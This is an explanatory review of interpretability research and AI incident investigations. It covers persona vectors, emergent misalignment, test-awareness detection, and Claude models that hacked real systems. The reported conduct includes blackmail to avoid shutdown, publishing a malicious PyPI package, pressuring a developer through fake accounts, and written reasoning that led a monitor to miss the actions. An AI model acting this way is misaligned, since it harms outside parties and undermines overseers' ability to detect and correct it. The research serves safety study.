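A later study of the same model produced a more specific prediction. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined how Haiku decides where to break a line in text with a fixed width, as in old emails and some source code. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but Haiku receives only a sequence of tokens, with no indication of how many characters each contains. It has to solve something like this:

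characters left = line width − characters so far

break the line if the next word needs more than the characters left

In the main example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide. The current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so Haiku starts a new line.

The counting happens mostly in attention heads in the first two layers. Each head uses the previous line break as a reference point. For the first few tokens of a line, it attends only to the break. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough estimate of how many tokens the line contains. The head in effect multiplies that estimate by an average token length of about four characters, then adjusts for unusually long or short tokens. Different heads cover different distances, and their combined output is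 more accurate than any single head's.

Haiku represents the count as a position along a curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions of its activations. The curve keeps 150 different counts far enough apart in a small space, whereas a straight line would have to be extremely long to do so.

Haiku represents the width of the previous lines on a separate curve. Heads in later layers, which the researchers call boundary heads, rotate one curve relative to the other so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger width. As a result, a boundary head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so Haiku combines several heads with different offsets.

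Near the end of the network, Haiku represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the likely next word in almost perpendicular directions. A single flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked places that needed a line break above places that didn't 91% of the time. The researchers also replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations with its average for other counts, and this changed where Haiku broke the line.

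### Misleading the count with two characters

To find inputs that would disrupt the count, Gurnee and colleagues examined what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which list changes to computer code, the symbols "@@" mark the start of a section. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend to the "@@" instead. This is useful in a diff, where counting may need to start after the symbols. In ordinary prose, an "@@" should make Haiku miscount the line's length.

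The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. Haiku, which had given a line break a probability of 0.79, no longer predicted one. As expected, the heads divided their attention between the previous line break and the "@@". The same trick misled Haiku when they asked it directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

To check whether any odd insertion would do the same, they tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break somewhat but left it the most likely next token. A few disrupted the prediction severely, and most of those were also symbols from computer code. Pairs that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to have a larger effect.

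The researchers correctly predicted an error, its direction and its cause inside the network, on inputs unlike those they had used to find the mechanism. But they did not predict how far the probability would fall. They also discovered the heads' response to "@@" by observing the heads on more text, rather than by deriving it from the weights.

Someone without the explanation could have found the same error by brute force, because there are only about 9,000 possible pairs of ordinary keyboard characters and running a small model on all of them takes little computation. The explanation narrowed the search to one promising pair and showed why that pair caused the error. Such an explanation would be much more useful for an error triggered by a long, specific phrase, because there would be too many possible phrases to try.

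### What made the prediction possible

The task is narrow and the right answer is easy to calculate. Gurnee and colleagues could wrap any text to any width and know each line's exact character count. They could then average the activations for every count from 1 to 150 and see the curve. Line breaking is also common in training data and Haiku does it well, and the researchers think this is why the mechanism is so clean.

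The researchers first trained probes for quantities that turned out not to match Haiku's own, and made little progress. They needed an attribution graph and its features to learn that the model tracks the current count and the line width separately. Once they knew the variables, they could describe the mechanism with simple geometry. After finding one boundary head, for example, they correctly predicted that there must be others.

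The researchers still don't know how Haiku determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, how it handles uncertainty about the count, or how it deals with words made of several tokens. Their approach also requires a variable whose value they can calculate, so it can't be used to study harmful intent.

A follow-up, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), tested how much of the behaviour such a geometric description captures. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to make its internal counting curve more regular, using lines of up to 300 characters, but didn't train it on where to break lines. Its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. This supports the idea that the curve matters, and does so in a different model from the one where researchers first described it.

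But the curve is only part of the explanation. In a parallel task, the model answered questions such as which month is four months after June. Training only the internal geometry raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%. Copying only the improved geometry into the original model raised accuracy to just 37.3%. The researchers recovered most of the gain when they instead copied the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. The training had therefore made other useful changes that the geometric account doesn't describe.

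### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that applies to any subject and uses the same calculation for every prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes this Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words that the model is inclined to say, now or later. The researchers measure how a tiny change in one layer's activations would affect the final layer's activations, at the same position and all later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts:

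J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in this layer's activations)

Each layer has its own matrix, J. Multiplying a layer's activations by its J, then applying the model's usual conversion into words, gives a ranked list of words. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, these lists included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

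Reading a concept in this way isn't enough to predict how the model will behave. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains one of Anthropic's examples, in which researchers altered the model's representation of the language of a Spanish passage. When asked a question that depended on the language, the model named Victor Hugo, a French author, but it still continued the passage in good Spanish. The lens apparently captures what the model uses for reports and deliberate reasoning, while more automatic behaviour is produced in some other way.

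Anthropic's researchers tested one general prediction. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts there. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new concepts from the activations largely reversed the improvement. However, this prediction concerns the average effect of training and doesn't identify which new prompts will cause trouble.

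Evidence on how well the lens works is mixed. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compares it with the older logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into words without J's correction. The Jacobian lens did worse on all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and on 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Those models are much older and smaller than Claude, so the result may not apply to it. On held-out text in newer open models, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that the lens was better than other linear methods at identifying lasting signals connected to the output. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) traces most of the lens's useful signal to a small share of the position pairs in the average, and proposes discarding the rest as noise.

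An extension called the J++ lens also tries to remove noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort activations into clusters, calculate a separate matrix for each cluster and combine the matrices while mostly ignoring the unhelpful ones. They report that the new lens more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

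That is an improvement in reading single cases. The matrix is general, but its output depends on the activations from a particular prompt. Either lens may help investigators explain a past incident, but a developer still has to run the model on a new prompt before applying the lens to it.

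## Predicting what fine-tuning will do to a model's character

Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little more on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it a task or a style, but it can also change behavior unrelated to those examples. A developer can see how an existing model answers a new prompt by running it, but the fine-tuned model doesn't exist until it has been trained. The simplest way to find out what fine-tuning will change is to fine-tune a copy and test it, which takes under an hour for a small model but can be very expensive for a frontier one. A mechanistic forecast would have to predict the changes from the original model and the training data alone.

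### An accidental discovery

The best-known surprise of this kind is now usually called emergent misalignment: training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model harmful in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues call it "a coincidental discovery". They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, to write insecure code, to find out whether models can describe behaviour they have learned. The model answered "No" when they asked whether it was aligned with human values.

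In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. As intended, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave harmful or illegal advice. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

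The code alone can't explain this. When the researchers added a reason for the same insecure code, such as a user who wants examples for teaching, training on it did not make the model broadly misaligned. Neither did training on secure code. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to express. The misaligned model still usually refused openly harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safeguards.

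How far the harm spread depended partly on how much the new questions resembled the training data. The model gave harmful answers more often when asked to answer in the form of Python code. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on number sequences full of values such as 666, which a model had produced after being told to be evil. The resulting model gave harmful answers most often when the questions had the same format as the training examples.

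According to Betley and colleagues, the original finding surprised even researchers in the field. This is a recollection rather than a set of forecasts recorded in advance, so it doesn't show how many experts would have predicted the result if asked. But the researchers who found it were looking for something else.

### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

A team at OpenAI then looked for the cause inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and used it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning:

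1. They ran both versions on 44 test prompts and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
2. They added each of these features to the original model's activations to see whether it became misaligned.
3. They subtracted the most effective ones from the misaligned models to see whether the misalignment went away.

Ten features passed both tests. The strongest responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary web text. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

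The team's explanation starts with pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text by and about all sorts of people. In doing so, it learns to imitate many characters, some of them nasty. If fine-tuning then rewards bad advice about car maintenance, one way to make that advice more likely is to strengthen a character who would give it. That character would behave badly in other ways too, which would explain why a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

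Evidence from reinforcement learning supports this account. This kind of training makes a model's own high-scoring answers more likely, so the model has no villainous examples to copy. OpenAI's o3-mini still became misaligned when researchers rewarded it for wrong answers, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". Other work suggests that such personas originate in pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model and still steer the finished model.

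Sparse autoencoders were more useful here than in Google DeepMind's work on harmful requests, probably because nobody at OpenAI knew in advance what to look for. The OpenAI team says it made faster progress with the autoencoder than with simpler methods.

The activity of the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the team's main comparison. But the team had found the feature by studying models it already knew to be misaligned, and it had to fine-tune each model before measuring the feature's activity. The result therefore explains the misalignment well but doesn't yet provide a way to predict it before fine-tuning.

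### Scoring the data before training

Runjin Chen and colleagues, in work with Anthropic in 2025, proposed a way to get a forecast from the training data. They begin with a named trait, such as dishonesty, and compute a persona vector for it. The model answers the same questions under two sets of instructions, one telling it to be dishonest and one telling it to be honest. Averaging its activations over the words of each answer, and then over all the answers, gives two lists of numbers for a layer, and the vector is the difference between them:

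persona vector *v* = average activations in dishonest answers − average activations in honest answers

This calculation has several versions. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) averages over many deceptive and honest characters, after subtracting what all the characters have in common.

Any answer now has a score along the vector. If *a* is the answer's average activations, the score is its projection:

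projection of an answer = (*a* · *v*) / length of *v*

A high score on its own doesn't mean much, because some subjects, such as questions about con artists, may score high whatever the answer. Chen and colleagues therefore compare each training answer with the one the model would have given by itself:

projection difference = average of (projection of the training answer − projection of the model's own answer to the same question)

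If the training answers score much higher for dishonesty than the model's own answers, learning to produce them should push the model toward dishonesty. Computing these scores only requires running the original model, so a developer could screen a dataset before training on it.

The original experiments used small open models and a few traits. They showed a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning had moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. That movement can be measured only after fine-tuning. It is harder to establish whether developers can identify dangerous datasets using scores computed from the data alone, and the most demanding test so far had mixed results.

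### False answers with no harmful content

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. None of the answers were harmful in themselves. The researchers made five datasets for each subject, with answers ranging from slightly wrong to nonsensical. When they trained the model on the mathematics datasets, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst.

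Before training, each dataset received a score on each of eight persona vectors. In every subject, the more wrong the answers were, the higher the dataset scored for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and the more misaligned the model became after training. Within one subject, the scores would therefore have roughly ranked the datasets by how much misalignment they would cause.

A simpler measurement, which uses the model's output probabilities and requires no analysis of its activations, also predicted misalignment. The researchers gave the original model a choice between a right answer and a wrong one and recorded the probability it assigned to each. The lower the probability it gave to the kind of answer it was about to be trained on, the more misaligned it became after fine-tuning. The correlations were above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another.

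The vectors failed a more realistic test. The researchers took 12 facts from recent news that the model knew and taught it a false version of each in two ways. In one, the training answers came from a model told to assert the false version and never admit it was false. In the other, they came from a model given a coherent story in which the false version was true. The researchers removed the instructions and stories before training. On 11 of the 12 facts, the answers based on a story caused less misalignment than the answers based on instructions.

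No screening method picked out the worse dataset. The content filter Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of these datasets, and GPT-4o, used as a judge of harmfulness, flagged at most 1.2%. Both tools flagged 76% to 99% of openly bad medical and financial advice. The persona vectors detected the false data that these tools missed, since both false datasets scored higher than matched true ones for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the two false datasets scored about the same as each other on every trait, so the vectors didn't show which would do more damage.

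The damage did track whether the model still represented the truth after training, which Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured with a probe for truthfulness. With the instructed answers, the more strongly the model still represented the true fact while asserting the false one, the more misaligned it was, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on the other. This fits the persona account quite well, because a model that asserts something it represents as false resembles a liar, whereas one that has come to represent the false fact as true resembles someone who is merely mistaken. It may also explain why the vectors failed. They score the training answers, which are false in both datasets, but whether the model comes to represent those answers as true depends on the training.

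The news experiment covers only 12 facts, and one of them, about Pluto, doesn't fit the pattern. The researchers compared each false dataset with a matched true one instead of with the model's own answers, so they did not test the projection difference exactly as originally defined. The probe also requires the fine-tuned model, so it can't screen data before fine-tuning.

### Changes that nobody has named

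Persona vectors cover only traits that someone has thought of. A developer with vectors only for dishonesty and sycophancy would not notice a dataset that made a model cruel to animals.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, avoid choosing a trait by using the data's own average activations. They run the original model on the training examples, average the activations at the last token of each, and add a multiple of this average while the model answers test questions:

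new activations = old activations + α × average activations on the training data

If the altered model starts naming pandas as its favourite animal, the method predicts that training on the data will have the same effect. The researchers tried it on datasets that give a model a preference without ever appearing to mention it. Human annotators and language models had screened the examples for any connection to the subject, and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in them. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers that name the preferred thing:

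| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the direction of the change correctly in three cases out of four, and its size about right in two. For Reagan, it predicted a modest increase, but the model's preference became very strong. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the preference nearly disappeared. That preference also fell after training on ordinary data, so something about fine-tuning itself must have caused the drop. The table probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. A developer making a real forecast wouldn't know which value was best.

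The method also doesn't entirely remove the need to think of the trait, since someone has to ask the model about its favourite animal. And at this scale, fine-tuning the model and checking the result takes little computation. That took 42 minutes for the panda preference, while predicting it took about 7 minutes on one processor.

### Forecasts from other models and from prompts

Several groups have tried to predict the effects of training without looking at activations. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, to show one trait at a time, and measured how 23 others changed. The traits ranged from cooperation to spitefulness. Some side effects are hard to guess. For example, training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests,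 and training it to claim to be sentient made it more inclined to preserve itself.

The researchers then compared ways of predicting these side effects. Each score is the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the changes measured after fine-tuning, so 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no better than chance.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
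| Telling the model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecast by Claude Opus 5.5, at best | 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| Forecast by the model itself | 0.24 |

The best predictor of how fine-tuning will change a model's character is a smaller or similar model that has had the same training. It doesn't explain the side effects, just as depth and weight decay predicted which rule a bracket model would follow without explaining why. Instructing the model to show the trait takes very little effort and predicts the changes fairly well. A strong language model reasoning from descriptions of the traits predicts them much less accurately, which suggests that human intuition about character is a poor guide here.

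The third row shows that much of the change is unrelated to the trait. Fine-tuning on almost anything pushed one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, back towards what it was before its developers gave it a character. Hunter and colleagues suggest that further training partly undoes the developers' work.

For reinforcement learning, the best predictor was again the same training on other models, at 0.63. But the side effects of fine-tuning and of reinforcement learning on the same trait correlated at only 0.42, so a trial with one method only weakly predicts the side effects of the other. Each combination of trait, method and model was trained only once, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

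None of these predictors uses activations, and the study's main comparison doesn't include persona vectors. The study still gives developers a baseline for testing them. Before concluding that a vector helps predict what fine-tuning will do, a developer should check that it predicts better than a one-line instruction to the original model.

### Which alignment training carries over

Developers also want to know which good behaviour will generalise. Anthropic faced this question after tests in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, using tests that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

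The obvious remedy, training on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in the training data also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such data to about 1%. The team then got the same improvement by training on conversations in which the user rather than the model faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. This took 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test.

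The rate depended heavily on how the answers were worded. In the last step of preparing the advice data, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%. A developer comparing the two datasets would have seen sensible advice in both, just as the two ways of teaching a false fact looked equally harmless.

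The team did make some successful predictions. It suspected that Claude's earlier safety training had included too few situations in which the model uses software tools, so in these tests Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. If so, the name of the AI in the story should matter, and misbehaviour was higher when the AI was not called Claude. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well should also help, even stories unrelated to blackmail. Training on such stories and on documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

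This reasoning is very close to OpenAI's account of personas, but it rests entirely on behavioural evidence. Kutasov and colleagues found several of their results surprising, and they say that the lack of full mechanistic explanations limits how well they can predict what their methods will do in new settings. Despite the success of their methods, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly.

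### How traits spread during reinforcement learning

Companies now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, which can spread a trait that nobody put in the data. Suppose a tenth of a model's attempts at a coding task include a boast about its work, and these attempts score a little higher than the rest. Training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so boasting becomes more common, even if the boasts don't raise the score themselves and only tend to accompany better code.

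A textbook model of selection makes this more precise. If *p* is the share of attempts that show the trait, then in each round

change in *p* ∝ *p*(1 − *p*) × (average score with the trait − average score without it)

A trait spreads about 25 times as fast when half of the attempts show it as when 1% do, if its advantage in score is the same. A harmful trait could therefore stay rare through most of a training run and then spread quickly. A trait that never appears can't spread in this model, although in a real network, training on one behaviour also changes others.

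Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal framework for questions like these. It is meant to measure separately the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can remove the cause of a bad trait instead of training against the trait itself. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, developed the framework with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and reports having checked it in experiments on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

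Like the persona vectors, this approach starts from a trait that someone has chosen to measure. It attributes changes in the trait to particular pressures, which shows why the trait is spreading in a given run. That may be enough for developers to step in before the trait becomes common. Forecasting the trait before the run begins would also require knowing how the model's attempts and their scores will change during training.

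### Warnings when the tests show nothing

Activations have the clearest advantage when a change has begun inside a model but its answers still look normal. OpenAI's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. The team's tests found no misalignment until 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. But the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active when 5% of the examples were bad. Anyone who saw this could have predicted, before the tests found any misalignment, that more of the same data would cause it.

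The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the team's main test of misalignment, but it deceived people more often in broader tests. This is a modest success in a new setting, because the team had chosen the feature by studying bad advice and insecure code, not cheating.

Both readings come from models that were already partly fine-tuned, so they can serve as an early warning during training but not as a screen before it. An early warning could still be very useful in a long, expensive run. For traits that are easy to provoke, it is usually better to start with prompting. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 32 traits in open models, recommends screening behaviour first and using persona vectors only for confirmation.

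Wang and colleagues at OpenAI point out that they had an easy case. They knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, it was common enough to find without much sampling, and the fine-tuning was brief. When they ignored their test prompts and ranked features only by how much their activation rose on the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, so a person reading the list might have noticed them. But they don't know whether anyone could tell which features on such a list cause harm without a test for the bad behaviour. Longer training may also change a model's activations so much that an autoencoder trained on the original model no longer describes them well.

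## Investigating misbehaviour in the frontier models of 2026

Interpretability researchers now spend much of their time investigating why finished models misbehave. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at understanding networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

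Lindsey gives practical reasons for the shift. Models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs may miss more problems. Claude and other models have attacked real people and systems, and developers need to find out why. Developers also need to anticipate what training will do to a model, since efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Only the work on training requires prediction, because monitoring catches misbehaviour as it happens and an investigation explains it afterwards.

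Neither monitoring nor investigation necessarily requires a complete circuit. Barez and colleagues mostly survey narrower safety applications, such as editing what a model knows, steering it and monitoring it. They also warn that a partial or incorrect understanding can give developers false confidence.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Most current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check this text for signs of misbehaviour, usually with another model's help. This works only if the important reasoning appears in the text. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

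A model may also recognise a test and behave better in it than in ordinary use. If it doesn't mention the test, neither its answers nor its written reasoning will reveal this.

One of Anthropic's main tools for finding unwritten thoughts is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May. It consists of two copies of the model under study:

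activations → written description → reconstructed activations

One copy learns to describe a set of activations in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding them accurately. A good description must therefore contain information about the activations, but nothing directly requires it to be true, and NLAs do make things up. Still, the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models that the researchers tested.

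Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs revealed cases in which the model seemed to register that it was in a test without saying so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* puts the rate at 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, and under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. However, coding problems differ from ordinary conversations in many ways besides being tests.

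NLAs also helped in an experiment where AI auditors had to discover a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. The auditors succeeded in less than 3% of runs with other interpretability tools and in 12–15% with NLAs, so even with NLAs they usually missed the motivation.

Researchers can also try to remove a model's awareness of a test. Google DeepMind cites work in which Lindsey's team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be less inclined to treat a situation as a test. If a model behaves worse after such steering, the ordinary test result was probably too optimistic. Steering a model's activations this way could improve a prediction without explaining the behaviour, provided that it doesn't change anything else that matters.

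### How Mythos 5 published malicious code

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. It found the cases by searching transcripts rather than monitoring activations. Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and identified four incidents in all.

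The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers by invitation for defensive security work. Its task was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a piece of secret data. The testers had told the model it had no internet access, but they had misconfigured the system, and by its thirtieth action it had reached the real internet.

Mythos 5 then read that one of the fictional company's users regularly installed a Python package that nobody had yet registered on PyPI, the public repository for such packages. It decided to register the name and publish malicious code under it. To open an account, it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and briefly searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It succeeded after more than a thousand actions. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all run by security companies that scan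 new packages. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into the company's live database.

Throughout the incidents, Claude wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took this at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

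Much of the evidence that changed Anthropic's mind came from questioning and rerunning the model. When investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action on its own, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only 1% as signs of a real system. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the rest were real or simulated.

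The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to upload the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. By the time it published the package, almost none did. The model was also about twice as likely to acknowledge harm (27% versus 13%) when told that its answer was a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

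They then edited the transcript and reran the model from just before it committed to its plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it carried on with its plan in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

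A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model read. The rate fell to 40% when three of the model's own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model continued largely because it had already started.

### What the activations added

Anthropic also looked for signs of uncertainty in Mythos 5's activations that didn't appear in its text. Alongside NLAs, it used a template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word in ordinary text. In sentences that called the environment simulated, activations resembled those for words such as "perhaps" and "probably" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

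The model referred to a simulation at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLAs described the situation as real, even though nothing in the model's surrounding text suggested that it was. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real one.

The payment page was real and looked real, so activations that recorded its appearance might have produced the same description whatever the model had concluded. The description therefore doesn't establish that the model secretly knew the truth. As with probes on untrained networks, finding information in the activations doesn't show that the model used it. Suppressing the signal and rerunning the model would test that more directly.

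Anthropic also applied NLAs to 2,430 answers in which the model told investigators that its actions were harmless. In 103 of them, about 4%, the NLAs consistently described the model as rationalising, for example as "building a justification for continuing". To count as consistent, such descriptions had to cover at least ten tokens in at least three of five attempts. Anthropic notes that the NLAs may simply have described the text, since the model really was writing an argument for continuing.

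Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own and only "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't reflect its internal state. It trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The clearest finding was that the model's behaviour hardly changed when there was evidence that the internet was real, and researchers didn't need access to activations to establish this.

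### Written reasoning that misled a monitor

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One that reviews transcripts after the event flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the events as not real. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. This fix was much simpler than adding an interpretability tool.

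Removing the written reasoning would have let the monitor catch Mythos 5, but it doesn't always help. In another incident, an internal research model with similar capabilities lost access to its assigned target and broke into unrelated systems nearby. The same monitor would probably have missed this if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused.

Anthropic's classifiers for blocking cyberattacks would have stopped each of the three incidents it tested them on. They flagged more than 40% of the models' turns, including many from before the models reached the internet. But Anthropic had turned these classifiers off because the assigned task was itself a cyberattack, and a detector for hacking can't separate the permitted part of such an exercise from the rest. Anthropic reports that newer monitors, designed to catch models leaving their test environments, reliably detect this behaviour.

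### Similar actions with different causes

The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica, although separate copies of the model judged 66% of the same evidence to be signs of a real system. It eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. That may have been luck, because when investigators reran it from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying the situation was real, it always backed off.

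The NLAs found little sign of hidden knowledge in this model. They indicated rationalisation at one point in the original transcript, after the model had established that its internet access was real. In follow-up questions, they also found it in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it wouldn't attack a real target but carried on anyway. They found no reliable signal in answers where the model chose to stop, but this comparison is weak if it covered only the 15 other answers to that question in which the model had ruled out an attack. Even if rationalisation were equally common in those answers, there would be roughly a 48% chance of finding none in 15.

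The cause was much easier to establish when Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name closely resembled that of its fictional target. The model wrote that the website and its users were real, but treated the company as part of the exercise. Adding a record of the company's registration made no difference, but a notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of runs in which the model interacted with the site from about 69% to 23%. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

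These results suggest that, in similar situations, evidence about authorisation should restrain Opus 4.7 but evidence that a target is real should not. Investigators reached this prediction from the model's text and a few edits to the transcript. It would be wrong for the research model, which did respond when told outright that its target was real.

### The UK test and the question of test awareness

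The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. It had deliberately given models internet access during a hacking challenge. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs across several models, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions in total, of which Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

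In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, using fake accounts to pressure its developer. The developer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI told Axios that it didn't yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

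Both organisations published further investigations in October and agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models did better. Better training might have made those models safer, or the models might have detected the evaluation.

The newer models may behave well in tests because of their training or because they recognise that they are being tested. Good behaviour in a test fits both explanations, but which one is right matters for predicting what the models will do outside tests. Internal evidence could be most useful here. If researchers suppressed the models' awareness of the test and the models still behaved well, that would support the explanation based on training.

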